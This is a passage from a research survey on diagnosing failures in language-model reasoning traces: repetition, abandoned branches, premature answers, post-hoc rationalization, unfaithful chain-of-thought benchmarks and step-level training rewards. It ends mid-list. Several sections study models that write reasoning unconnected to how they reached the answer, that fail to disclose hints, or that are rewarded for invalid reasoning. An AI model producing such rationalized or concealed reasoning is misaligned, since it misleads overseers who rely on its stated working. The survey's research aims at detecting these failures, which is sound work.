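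The label for step 7 depends on how the parser classifies "So the diagonal is √89." If it is a derivation from step 6, the step is infeasible. If it is a commitment to an answer, the definition of premature finalization seems to apply, because the answer contradicts an established result. But the test for that label checks only whether the answer is correct and complete, so the step would pass, and ARBOR could miss the kind of bad inference that final-answer grading also misses.

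### Do experts agree with the labels?

Four language-technology researchers reviewed steps that ARBOR or a simpler detector had flagged, usually about 45 per method for each kind of failure. They judged in context whether each step was the kind of failure it had been flagged as. A method's precision is the share of its flagged steps that the researchers confirmed. Its recall is the share of all confirmed steps, including those flagged by other methods, that it had flagged.

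| Failure | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | ARBOR | 64% | 37% |
| Repetition | Similar text nearby | 62% | 45% |
| Repetition | Recurring runs of words | 49% | 31% |
| Underthinking, before an answer | ARBOR | 32% | 71% |
| Underthinking, before an answer | Words such as "alternatively" | 27% | 62% |
| Post-answer attempt | ARBOR | 77% | 87% |
| Post-answer attempt | Redundant text after the answer | 11% | 13% |
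| Unsupported deduction | ARBOR | 78% | 80% |
| Unsupported deduction | Process reward model | 9% | 9% |
| Unsupported deduction | Least confident steps | 11% | 11% |

ARBOR was no better than text similarity at finding repetition. Reviewers confirmed 28 of the steps flagged by each method. This is surprising because ARBOR labeled as repetition only 5% of the text that the similarity measure flagged, compared with 3% of text chosen at random.

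The two standards differ mainly over restatements. Li, Wang and colleagues showed one reviewer 45 restatements that ARBOR doesn't count. The reviewer judged 16 of the 25 restatements of the model's own results to be repetition, but only 5 of the 20 restatements of facts from the puzzle. Similar wording is therefore weak evidence that a model has redone a derivation, but fairly good evidence that a reader would call the step repetition.

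The low precision on underthinking is hard to interpret. Whether a branch can still succeed can be calculated, and ARBOR's engine can do that better than a person who sees only the text. But reviewers also had to agree that the model had left the branch. In 11 cases, they couldn't tell whether the abandoned branch was workable. After seeing ARBOR's record of the branch, they settled 9 of these cases and agreed with ARBOR on 7, which barely changed the precision.

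ARBOR did much better on unsupported deductions, but the comparison with the process reward model wasn't equal. That model was trained on mathematics, not puzzles, and had no access to the exact rules. The researchers also made it flag the lowest-scoring 1% to 2% of steps in each trace, to match the amount of text ARBOR flagged. The 9% therefore doesn't show how well the model would do on mathematical solutions, or with a threshold that let it flag nothing in a sound trace.

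The recall figures for unsupported deductions add almost no information because they mostly show which method supplied the confirmed errors. Of the 44 confirmed errors, 35 came from steps ARBOR flagged, 4 from steps the reward model flagged and 5 from the least confident steps. These shares are 80%, 9% and 11%, the same as the reported recall. The reviewed categories also didn't include premature finalization, so the 78% figure doesn't apply to it.

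### What each type costs

The next table compares three measures of harm. The first is the share of all tokens on the flagged steps. The second is the median share of a trace that a failure "opens", such as everything the model writes between leaving a workable branch and returning to it. The third is an *odds ratio*, which compares traces with and without the failure:

odds ratio = (wrong / right endings with it) ÷ (wrong / right endings without it)

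The odds ratios adjust for the task and the length of the trace, and they leave out traces that ran out of tokens.

| Type | Flagged steps | Trace opened | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-derivation | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.98 |
| Derive-after-prune | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.66 |
| Redundant re-verification | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.37 |
| Subgoal churn | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.28 |
| Branch abandonment | 0.3% | 20.8% | 1.07 |
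| Subgoal abandonment | 0.06% | 46.7% | 1.24 |
| Post-answer attempt | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.08 |
| Premature finalization | 0.04% | 4.9% | 10.12 |
| Infeasible derivation | 1.2% | 2.6% | 2.90 |
| False rejection | 0.2% | 37.5% | 0.87 |
| False verdict | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.70 |

The odds ratio of 10.12 for premature finalization applies to the odds of a wrong ending, not the probability. If 20% of comparable traces without premature finalization end wrong, their odds are 0.25. Multiplying by 10.12 gives odds of 2.53, or a 72% chance of a wrong ending. With re-derivation's odds ratio of 0.98, the chance would stay at about 20%.

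The middle column can overstate the waste. If a model abandons one workable route and solves the puzzle by another, everything it writes on the successful route counts as waste from the abandonment, so the 46.7% for subgoal abandonment includes useful work.

Repetition uses fewer tokens than work on lines of reasoning that can no longer succeed. Li, Wang and colleagues looked at 441 traces that ran out of tokens on problems where another attempt had finished. They estimate that only 2% of these traces would have finished if they had regained the tokens used on repetition. Work on lines that could no longer succeed took 56% of the tokens in unfinished traces and 43% in finished ones.

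### Which of these associations suggest a cause?

The largest odds ratio is mostly a consequence of how the failure is defined. Premature finalization means committing to an answer that fails the test, so a model that keeps that answer must end up wrong. Models kept about half of these answers as their final ones. When the researchers counted only commitments that the model later revised, the odds ratio fell to 2.11. Among attempts at the same problem it was 1.41, with a 95% interval of 0.92 to 2.26, so there may be no association.

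The 0.98 for re-derivation combines two opposite associations that partly cancel. Re-derivation went with right endings in the house puzzles and with wrong endings in the 24 Game. Among attempts at the same problem, the odds ratio was 1.49, with an interval of 1.18 to 1.88. This doesn't show that repeating a derivation causes failure, because a model that is already stuck may both go over old results and end up wrong.

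Some of the low odds ratios reflect selection. A post-answer attempt can happen only after the model has found a correct solution, so its odds ratio of 0.08 is no reason to encourage further searching. Among failed traces, 17.7% contained a correct solution at some point.

There is better evidence that infeasible derivations do harm, because the tree shows whether the answer depends on one:

| Task | Wrong answers that depend on one | Right answers that depend on one |
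|---|---|---|
| House puzzles | 35% | 15% |
| 24 Game | 65% | 1% |
| Planning | 79% | 13% |

The model's first later check caught only 5% to 31% of these errors, depending on the task, and most of the rest either passed a check or were never checked. The tree records only how the written results depend on each other. Measuring causal influence would take an experiment that corrected the bad step.

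Li, Wang and colleagues also used the number of failures of each type to predict which traces would reach a wrong answer. After they adjusted for length, the AUC was 0.95, compared with 0.91 for five text-based and model-based signals combined. ARBOR did better partly because some of its rules use the correct solution, which the other signals don't. On the house puzzles alone, the other signals did better, with an AUC of 0.75 compared with ARBOR's 0.67.

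### Three puzzles with exact rules

The main results come from one model on three tasks: house puzzles, the 24 Game, and planning problems such as stacking blocks. In all three, a program can check whether a step follows and whether a solution is still reachable. Li, Wang and colleagues say that mathematical proof, open-ended reasoning and work by AI agents are outside ARBOR's scope, because it is hard to extract the state from the text and "a branch that could still succeed" has no clear meaning.

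They also ran smaller and larger models from the same family, with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, on between 80 and 88 problems per task. Every type of failure appeared at all three sizes. Re-derivations and infeasible derivations became rarer between the smallest model and the middle one, but not between the middle one and the largest. Premature finalization did not clearly become rarer. Applying ARBOR to another model family would require adapting the parser and testing it again.

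Warning a model before it fails could be more useful than labeling the failure afterwards. On the 24 Game, the tree before a step could be used to distinguish steps where the model abandoned a branch from similar steps where it stayed on course, with an AUC of 0.91. The signals were weaker on the other two tasks, and nobody has tested whether acting on them prevents failures.

### Redundancy as distance from the shortest path

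Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoTJudger*, use a language model instead of exact rules, so their method applies to ordinary questions in mathematics, science and programming. GPT-5 splits a trace into steps and labels what each one does. A program then joins the steps into a graph:

1. It links each step to the next, leaving out irrelevant ones.
2. It adds shortcuts around mistakes that the model corrects, approaches it replaces, and checks that merely confirm a result.
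3. It lists the paths from the start to each correct answer, from shortest to longest.
4. GPT-5 reads each path on its own and judges whether the answer can be rigorously derived from it. The first one that passes is the *shortest effective path*.

The redundancy ratio is the share of steps outside this path:

R = (all steps − steps on the shortest path) / all steps

The seven-step rectangle solution should have no effective path, because none of its routes contains a valid derivation of √89. If step 6 were corrected to l² + w² = 169 − 80 = 89, steps 2, 3, 6 and 7 would be enough, and the ratio would ideally be 3/7, or about 0.43.

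These are averages over 896 questions for five of the 21 models:

| Model | Correct answers | Tokens | Steps | Steps on the path | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.3% | 4,160 | 10.7 | 7.0 | 0.33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.4% | 1,080 | 21.5 | 9.1 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.5% | 451 | 21.8 | 11.9 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.8% | 4,313 | 149.8 | 12.4 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.3% | 6,955 | 181.2 | 46.8 | 0.87 |

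The step counts are hard to compare across models. Gemini 3 Pro has about 390 tokens per step and DeepSeek-R1 about 29, although the method is supposed to make steps similar in size. This gap may be because the token count includes hidden reasoning while the graph covers only a visible summary. If so, Gemini's low ratio would describe the summary.

"Redundant" is also much broader here than in ARBOR. It includes wrong turns and checks that could have found an error but didn't. On ARBOR's tasks, 62% of the tokens in correct traces were in steps that the final answer didn't depend on, but only 5.7% of all tokens were in steps with a failure label. Much of the rest was exploration. A solver can't know the shortest path before finding it, so a high ratio is a fair criticism of a written solution but not necessarily of a trace.

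### Stagnation without an exact repeat

A model can also go nowhere while writing new and correct statements. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NeuReasoner*, call this *stagnation* and give GPT-5 a prompt for detecting it. A trace is stagnant if it does any of the following for at least three consecutive steps or paragraphs:

- rewrites an equation without isolating anything new, as in x = 5 − y, then y = 5 − x, then x + y = 5;
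- switches back and forth between strategies without ruling anything out;
- explains the goal or definitions at length without deriving anything;
- checks cases that it has already dealt with.

Under the prompt, a long derivation isn't a loop if it is still making progress by narrowing the range of possible solutions. In one example, the task is to count the pairs of integers that satisfy x² + xy + y² = 91. The solver works out that y must lie between −11 and 11, which leaves only 23 values to try. It then checks remainders after division by 3, 4 and 8, which rules nothing out. Each check is new, so a detector of repeated results could miss the lack of progress.

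Requiring three consecutive steps has the opposite weakness. In ARBOR's traces, the typical re-derivation came between 29 and 70 steps after the original, depending on the task. An isolated repeat at that distance wouldn't count as stagnation. The rectangle solution wouldn't count either, because only steps 4 and 5 stall before step 6 introduces something new.

Dong and colleagues also trained a small network to recognise stagnation from a model's internal activity as it writes. The network was right 86.2% of the time and found 93.6% of the stagnant cases. A judge model supplied the labels, so these figures measure agreement with the judge, not with people. When the network detects a loop, the system inserts a marker that prompts the model to summarise its failed attempts and change approach. Removing this part lowered one model's accuracy on 500 maths problems from 96.3% to 94.7%.

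### When the missing steps matter more

None of these methods is designed to detect reasoning that a model leaves out. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025) found that omissions were the most common problem in reasoning about programming tasks. Twenty-one people reviewed 3,772 steps by six models on 100 tasks, judging efficiency, logical consistency and completeness. Problems with completeness made up 44.5% of the total. The most frequent was a failure to consider unusual inputs, at 32.2%.

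The prompt asked each model to set out its reasoning in numbered steps, and the models wrote only about six per task. The figures therefore apply to something closer to a written solution than to a raw reasoning trace, which would probably contain more repetition.

Xue and colleagues also shortened the reasoning on tasks the models had solved. On standard tasks, the models often still succeeded with 10% to 30% fewer steps. On hard tasks, the same cut significantly reduced their success rate.

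## Detecting answers fixed before the derivation

The rectangle solution gives the diagonal in its first line, before any reasoning. Opening with the answer is not a fault in itself. "The diagonal is √89, because l² + w² = 13² − 2·40 = 89" is a complete proof, and mathematicians usually state a theorem before they prove it.

Fixing the answer before the derivation becomes a fault when the solver uses that answer as an unstated premise. Suppose the solver writes "(l + w)² = 169, and we want 89, so we subtract 80." Subtracting 80 is right, because 2lw = 80. But the solver found 80 by working back from 89, so the line gives the reader no reason to believe that the answer is 89.

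A model can also settle on an answer internally before it writes the reasoning. Researchers call the text that follows *post-hoc reasoning*. It may be sound or unsound, and the answer doesn't have to appear early in it. ARBOR's premature finalization differs because it covers only answers that fail a check.

### A rubric for the use of a known answer

Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CoTranslator*, train small models on solutions written by larger ones. Giving the larger model the answer along with the question saves computation, because it doesn't have to keep trying until it gets the answer right. The risk is that it justifies the answer instead of deriving it. To measure this, the researchers gave GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, a rubric with separate entries for:

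- whether the complete answer appears in the reasoning, and where it first appears;
- whether the solver acknowledges that someone supplied the answer;
- whether the solver used the supplied answer to avoid work, which they call an *answer-dependent shortcut*;
- whether the reasoning contains an independent derivation from the question.

A solver takes a shortcut by choosing a method because it leads to the supplied answer, checking only that answer, or asserting it in place of missing steps. A solver may mention the answer, work backwards from facts in the question, guess an answer from the problem and then prove it, or check the answer after a full derivation.

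The judge needs a quotation showing that the answer came from outside the derivation. The rectangle solution contains no such evidence, so the judge shouldn't record a shortcut, even though step 7 states √89 without showing the subtraction. The derivation would count as partial, because steps 2 and 3 are a sound start. The solution gets a poor grade because of the missing step, wherever √89 came from.

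It makes sense to record shortcuts and derivations separately. A solver might skip the search by choosing a method only because it leads to the known answer, and still write out every step of the proof.

Tang and colleagues also trained a second model to rewrite these solutions in the style of ones written from the question alone. The rewritten solutions had fewer shortcuts and mentioned the answer later. They were also better for training. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 26.2% on six mathematics tests after training on the rewritten versions of one teacher's solutions, compared with 7.4% after training on the originals. But the rewriting model worked only from text whose author knew the answer, so a grader can't conclude from a late answer and natural-sounding exploration that the reasoning came first.

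### From the tests of 2023 to an answer after every sentence

Finding out when a model's answer became fixed requires an experiment. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues used two that researchers still build on. In *early answering*, the experimenter cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer at once. In *adding mistakes*, the experimenter puts an error into the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, it may not have depended on the removed or altered text. But the answer can also stay the same after an added mistake because the model detected the error and ignored it.

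Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, apply the early-answering idea to every sentence of a reasoning trace:

1. They cut the trace after sentence i.
2. They add a marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the words "Therefore, the final answer is", so that the model has to answer.
3. They record the model's answer and its confidence, p_i, which is the probability of the most likely next token.

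They compare p_i with a threshold halfway between the confidence without any reasoning, p_0, and the confidence after the full trace, p_n:

τ = p_0 + (p_n − p_0) / 2

The model has no guess when its confidence is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, it has a *mid-guess* if its current answer differs from its final answer, and a *final guess* if the two match. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, p_i − p_{i−1}.

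Here is how this would work on a reasoning trace for the rectangle problem, with made-up probabilities:

| Last sentence before the cut | Forced answer | Confidence | Change | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no reasoning) | 13 | 0.20 | – | no guess |
| l + w = 13 and lw = 40. | 13 | 0.30 | +0.10 | no guess |
| So l² + w² = 169 and the diagonal is 13. | 13 | 0.80 | +0.50 | mid-guess |
| Wait, that leaves out 2lw. | √89 | 0.25 | −0.55 | no guess |
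| l² + w² = 169 − 80 = 89. | √89 | 0.95 | +0.70 | final guess |
| Sides of 8 and 5 also give 89. | √89 | 0.96 | +0.01 | final guess |

The threshold is 0.58, and the boundary is the sentence with the subtraction. The formula uses confidence in whichever answer is ahead, so a sudden wrong guess could produce the largest rise. This didn't happen in the competition traces the researchers examined most closely, where cutting at the boundary always gave the same answer as the full trace.

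### Where the boundary falls and what comes after it

Scalena and colleagues tested three open models on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. In most traces, a single sentence accounted for most of the rise in confidence. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

Where the boundary fell depended more on the model than on the task. A Gemma 4 model's answer was often fixed after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b's after 43% to 68%. The researchers left out traces in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning. Those are the clearest cases of an answer fixed in advance, so including them would move the average boundary earlier.

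Models often kept hedging and rechecking after the boundary, but their confidence never fell back below the threshold. To test whether the later text affected the answer, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning by up to 5 in either direction. The table shows how often the model kept its original answer.

| Numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after the boundary |
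|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues call the later reasoning *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. The table supports a weaker claim. When they changed the later numbers, the intact derivation before the boundary was still available to the model. Their test of the earlier numbers also deleted everything after the boundary, which left the model no clean copy. Changing half of the later numbers still altered 28% of the answers, so that text still affected the model's output. The researchers also caution that the later reasoning may have functions that a forced answer doesn't reveal.

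They also trained a small network to recognise the final-guess stage from a model's internal activity, so that the model could stop early. On MATH problems, stopping the first time the network detected this stage cut the reasoning by 39% and kept 89% of the full accuracy, a drop of about 9 percentage points from 80%. Waiting for five detections in a row cut the reasoning by 26% and kept 98% of the full accuracy. On logic puzzles, stopping early cut the reasoning by only 6% and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%.

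A step after the boundary can still be essential to the proof. A model's answer might be fixed at √89 as soon as the model writes "subtract 2lw from 169". The subtraction itself would then have little causal influence on the answer, but a grader who deleted everything after the boundary would leave the written solution incomplete.

### Does early confidence go with worse reasoning?

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, looked for a link between settling on an answer early and reasoning badly. They cut each reasoning trace at eleven evenly spaced points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and forced the model to answer several times from each point. They defined confidence at each point as the share of these answers that matched the model's final answer.

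They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between confidence and position in the trace. The correlation is 1 if confidence rises at every point and close to 0 if there is no trend. They call a trace *prematurely confident* if its correlation is below 0.4.

But a rank correlation ignores how much the model's confidence rises. A model that starts at 90% and gains one point at each cut scores a perfect 1, although it was nearly certain from the start. A trace can also score low because the model's confidence jumps around or never rises. The researchers checked their grouping against a second measure that uses the size of the changes, and the two measures agreed on more than 87% of traces.

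They used o3-mini as a judge to count flaws in traces by two models with 32 billion parameters:

| Questions | Flaws per trace: early-confident | Flaws per trace: gradually confident | With at least one flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CSQA) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 40.0% and 16.2% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 2.78 | 2.50 | 91.5% and 81.9% |
| Law school admission (LSAT) | 5.84 | 4.36 | about 94% for both |
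| Multi-step stories (MuSR) | 1.14 | 1.05 | 66.1% and 63.3% |

Early-confident traces had more flaws on all four sets, but the difference was large only on the common-sense questions, where they had 2.8 times as many. On GPQA and MuSR, the difference was about 10%. Wrong answers don't fully explain the pattern. Among right answers to the common-sense questions, with the cutoff moved to 0.5, 12.5% of early-confident traces had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others.

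The most common flaw was a conclusion that contradicts the model's own reasoning, which is consistent with an answer that later reasoning can't change. But the paper's main example is doubtful. The model must choose which idea a man named James might dislike. It writes that he would probably favour the "control model", and it chooses "manual". Gai and colleagues treat this as a contradiction, but the model was right to rule out an idea he would probably like. The model was at least 92% confident throughout, so it still seems to have committed to its answer early.

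### Training against early confidence

To discourage early commitment, Gai and colleagues add a penalty during training. They cut each solution at six points and measure c, the share of ten forced answers that are correct:

penalty = η · (0.5c₀ + 0.3c₂₀ + 0.1c₄₀ − 0.1c₆₀ − 0.3c₈₀ − 0.5c₁₀₀)

The subscripts are percentages of the solution's length, and η sets the penalty's strength. With η = 1, a solution whose forced answers are always correct gets 0. An even rise from 0 to 1 gets −0.7, which is a bonus. A sudden jump from 0 to 1 halfway through gets −0.9, the largest possible bonus. Despite its name, "progressive confidence shaping" therefore favours late answers over gradual ones. This is probably appropriate, because Scalena and colleagues found that confidence usually jumps.

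The largest gains were on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. On the hard version, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 61.1% accuracy, compared with 19.1% under ordinary final-answer training. The share of all traces containing a flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%, and the share of correct-answer traces containing one fell from 23.5% to 9.2%. On the easy version, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%.

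Some of the gain on the hard version comes from crediting failed attempts whose unfinished reasoning would have led to the right answer, which is unrelated to premature confidence. When the researchers applied the formula only to successful attempts, accuracy improved by 24 percentage points, compared with 42 for the full method. On AIME 2025, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 36.7% to 43.3%, or two more problems out of 30.

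Another test checked whether models disclose their use of outside information. On AIME problems with a misleading hint added to the question, the share of traces that mentioned the hint rose from 15.2% to 22.2%.

### Decoding an answer before the reasoning starts

Forcing an answer shows the answer a model would give at a given point. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) instead looks for the answer in the model's internal activity just before the model starts to reason. The study used five small instruction-tuned models and four kinds of yes-or-no question.

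Their method takes the average activity before answers that turn out to be "yes" and subtracts the average before answers that turn out to be "no". The result is a direction, w. The more closely the activity on a new question points along w, the more likely the answer is to be "yes". These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, where an AUC of 1 means that the method separates the two answers perfectly:

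| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The final answer was hardest to predict on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. On that task, the other four models had AUCs between 0.69 and 0.78.

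An experimenter may be able to predict a model's answer before the model has settled on it. On the sports questions, predictions of Gemma 2 9B's answers had an AUC of 0.956, but replacing its reasoning with an ellipsis changed 52% of a sample of its correct answers. On anachronisms, where the AUC was at least 0.988 for every model, substituting misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers. The internal activity seems to show which answer a model is leaning toward, but the reasoning can still change that answer.

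Cox and colleagues then changed the activity by adding a multiple of w as the model wrote:

new activity = old activity + α·w

A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". These pushes often reversed correct answers, more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. GPT-5 mini then read the reasoning that led to the reversed answers. Some of it contained false premises, which the researchers call *confabulation*. In one case, the model justified calling a sports statement plausible by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other reasoning had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow, which they call *non-entailment*. A considerable share had both faults, especially after stronger pushes.

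A marker needs a fact check to catch confabulated reasoning, since each step may still follow from the last, and a test of whether each step follows to catch non-entailment, since each statement may still be true. The rectangle solution has both faults, in steps 6 and 7, but that doesn't mean the model fixed its answer in advance, because ordinary carelessness can cause the same faults.

The push also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so Cox and colleagues acknowledge that it may have affected that answer directly instead of changing an earlier belief. They also had little success changing the answers of the one reasoning model they tried, so the results may not apply to models with long reasoning traces.

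### Reasoning written backwards from a known answer

In these experiments, the researchers have to infer when the answer was fixed. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, know it from the start, because they give the model both a question and a finished response and have it write reasoning to connect them. They measure the reasoning's dependence on the response in three ways:

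- *Lexical anchoring* is the share of the response's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning.
- *Trajectory anchoring* is how much easier each next word of the reasoning is to predict for a model that can see the response.
- *Probabilistic anchoring* is how much easier the response is to predict for a model that has read the reasoning.

Probabilistic anchoring can't identify bad reasoning alone, because a sound derivation also makes its answer easy to predict. Trajectory anchoring is closer to what a grader would want to know. In symbols, it is the average over all words of

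H(next word | question, reasoning so far) − H(next word | question, response, reasoning so far)

where H is again entropy.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end can leave its reasoning at least as dependent on that answer. With this instruction, lexical anchoring fell slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2 on the paper's scale, but trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.5. Peng and colleagues compare this to a person who is told not to think of a white bear and then can't stop thinking of one, though the analogy is speculative.

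It worked better to have the model first write an outline of operations such as planning, inference and evaluation, without any results, and then fill it in. This reduced all three measures, including trajectory anchoring, which fell to 33.3.

Two judge models then scored 500 traces per method, once without seeing the response and once with it. The first two columns show how well the reasoning stands alone (higher is better), and the last two show how much it seems to depend on the response (lower is better).

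| Instruction to the writer | Stands alone: Claude Opus 4.6 | Stands alone: GPT-5.4 | Dependence: Claude Opus 4.6 | Dependence: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.38 | 3.58 | 3.56 | 4.48 |
| Hide the response | 4.44 | 3.69 | 3.59 | 4.38 |
| Write an outline first | 4.62 | 4.11 | 3.45 | 4.16 |

Both judges rated the reasoning as slightly more self-contained when the writer had hidden the response, although the trajectory measure had risen. They disagreed on whether hiding the response reduced the dependence. The figures may not apply to mathematics, because the questions were open-ended chat requests, where a response has many details that the reasoning can reveal.

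### What a sound proof shows when its author knew the answer

Whether a step follows doesn't depend on what its author knew. A student who looks up √89 and then writes the correct subtraction has a valid proof, and a marker has no reason to deduct points. But the proof is weaker evidence of the student's ability, because it doesn't show that they could have found √89 unaided.

Suppose half of a class can solve the problem, and 90% of those students write a sound proof whether or not they see the answer. Of the other students, 10% write one without the answer and 50% with it. If a student writes a sound proof without seeing the answer, the chance that they can solve the problem rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%. If they saw the answer, it rises only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 64%.

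The same applies to someone who reads a model's working to learn why it gave an answer. A sound derivation shows that the answer is right, but it doesn't show whether the model already had √89 from memory or a hint. If it did, it might have written an equally confident derivation for a wrong answer.

### Why the seven lines can't show when the model settled on √89

Three models could write exactly the same rectangle solution but settle on the answer at different times. The table gives made-up probabilities that each model would answer √89 if an experimenter cut off its text at the point shown.

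| Text so far | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Step 1 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Steps 1 to 5 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Steps 1 to 6 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Steps 1 to 7 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Model A's answer is fixed at √89 before it writes anything. Model B guesses √89 in step 1 and keeps that answer. Model C also guesses √89 in step 1, but step 6 makes 13 more likely. It still writes √89 in the last line because models choose words partly at random, so an unlikely answer sometimes comes out. A grader who reads only the seven lines sees the same text in all three cases.

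Even these probabilities don't show whether Model A recalled √89 from training or derived it in a hidden reasoning trace. To find out, an experimenter would have to cut the hidden trace as well.

### Can people and judges recognise post-hoc reasoning?

*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 1,000 traces by four models on questions in logic, mathematics, biology and general knowledge. Two experts labelled each trace as faithful or unfaithful to the model's actual reasoning. They attributed about 42% of the unfaithful traces to post-hoc reasoning and most of the rest to broken reasoning chains, such as those with skipped steps. Of the 790 traces with right answers, they labelled 185 (23%) as unfaithful.

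The experts agreed closely, with a kappa of at least 0.81 in every domain, but only after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. They also worked from the text alone, so their labels record visible signs of post-hoc reasoning, such as arguing at length for the chosen option and barely considering the others. For one trace, the stated reason is "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". If a model settled on its answer early and then wrote a balanced argument, they would probably label the trace faithful.

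The researchers compared eleven detection methods with these labels. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 100 on the algebra problems.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 37.4 | 40.7 | 10.1 | 13.6 |
| Early answering | 53.3 | 28.6 | 10.7 | 30.3 |
| Adding mistakes | 66.7 | 59.2 | 42.6 | 40.0 |
| Judge model, whole trace | 67.8 | 73.3 | 54.5 | 41.6 |

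Early answering did worse than random guessing on Qwen's traces. Adding mistakes did better, perhaps because each line of an algebra solution depends closely on earlier ones. The judge model scored between 41.6 and 79.2 across all four subjects.

Shen and colleagues conclude that judge models detect unfaithful reasoning best. But the judge is given the same definitions as the experts and relies on the same text, so it has an advantage in matching their labels. Early answering measures something the experts couldn't see. When it disagrees with them, the benchmark counts that as an error, although the experts may be wrong.

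The judge's scores were also lower on GPT-4o mini and Gemini than on the two open models. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincing but misleading explanations. A simpler reason seems to be that GPT-4o mini and Gemini produced fewer unfaithful traces, which lowers F1 even for random guessing. On the algebra problems, random guessing scored around 40 on the open models but between 10 and 14 on the other two.

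## Using step scores as training rewards

When a judge model accepts a convincing but faulty step, it gives one solution the wrong score. If developers train a model on that judge's scores, the model learns to write more steps of that kind.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to each problem, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded solutions more likely. Most of the experiments below use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares solutions to the same problem. The *advantage* of a solution, here a score for the whole text and not for one step, is

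A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training raises the probability of every word in a solution with a positive advantage and lowers it in a solution with a negative one. If the reward depends only on the final answer, training treats sound and unsound steps in the same solution alike.

Developers can add step scores to the final-answer reward, use them to choose which solutions to train on, or assign them to the words in particular steps. The table shows the advantages of four solutions to the rectangle problem. A step counts as unsound if it is false, unsupported or based on an earlier error.

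| Solution | Sound steps | Final answer only | Step score added | Solutions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Derives √89 correctly | 4 of 4 | +1.00 | +1.20 | +1.00 |
| B. The seven flawed lines | 4 of 7 | +1.00 | +0.74 | not used |
| C. Starts well, forgets 2lw, answers 13 | 3 of 4 | −1.00 | −0.70 | not used |
| D. Guesses sides of 9 and 4, answers √97 | 1 of 4 | −1.00 | −1.24 | −1.00 |

In the "step score added" column, the reward is 0.6 for a right answer plus 0.4 times the share of sound steps. This reduces the credit for B but still encourages all seven of its lines, including the false equation. Filtering keeps the right answer with the best steps and the wrong answer with the worst steps, so the model learns nothing from B.

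Only the last option can treat B's lines differently. If step 3 has a score of +0.5 and step 6 has −1.5, adding B's overall advantage of +1 gives +1.5 and −0.5. Training then encourages step 3 and discourages step 6.

The rewards described in earlier sections are variations on the same scheme. Mang and colleagues replace the final-answer reward with a rubric score, SPRING adds credit for new deductions, and Setlur and colleagues add credit for steps that raise the chance of success.

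### How often final-answer rewards credit bad steps

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, judged every step in about 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Half of the solutions with right answers (194 of 388) contained at least one wrong step. Overall, 18.2% of the steps in these solutions were wrong, and a reward based only on the final answer would have encouraged them. In solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct, and the same reward would have discouraged them.

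Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, describe the problem with a short formula. Let α be the probability that the model reasons validly, and ε the probability that invalid reasoning still reaches the right answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds, the expected reward is

α + ε(1 − α)

With α = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, the expected reward is 0.64. If the model gets better at reaching right answers through invalid reasoning, so that ε rises to 0.3, the reward rises to 0.72 even though the model reasons validly no more often. The share of right answers with invalid reasoning rises from 6% to 17%.

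### Filtering solutions by their steps

Ye and colleagues' remedy, PROF (Process Consistency Filter), keeps the final-answer reward and uses a process reward model only to select solutions:

1. The model writes more solutions than training will use.
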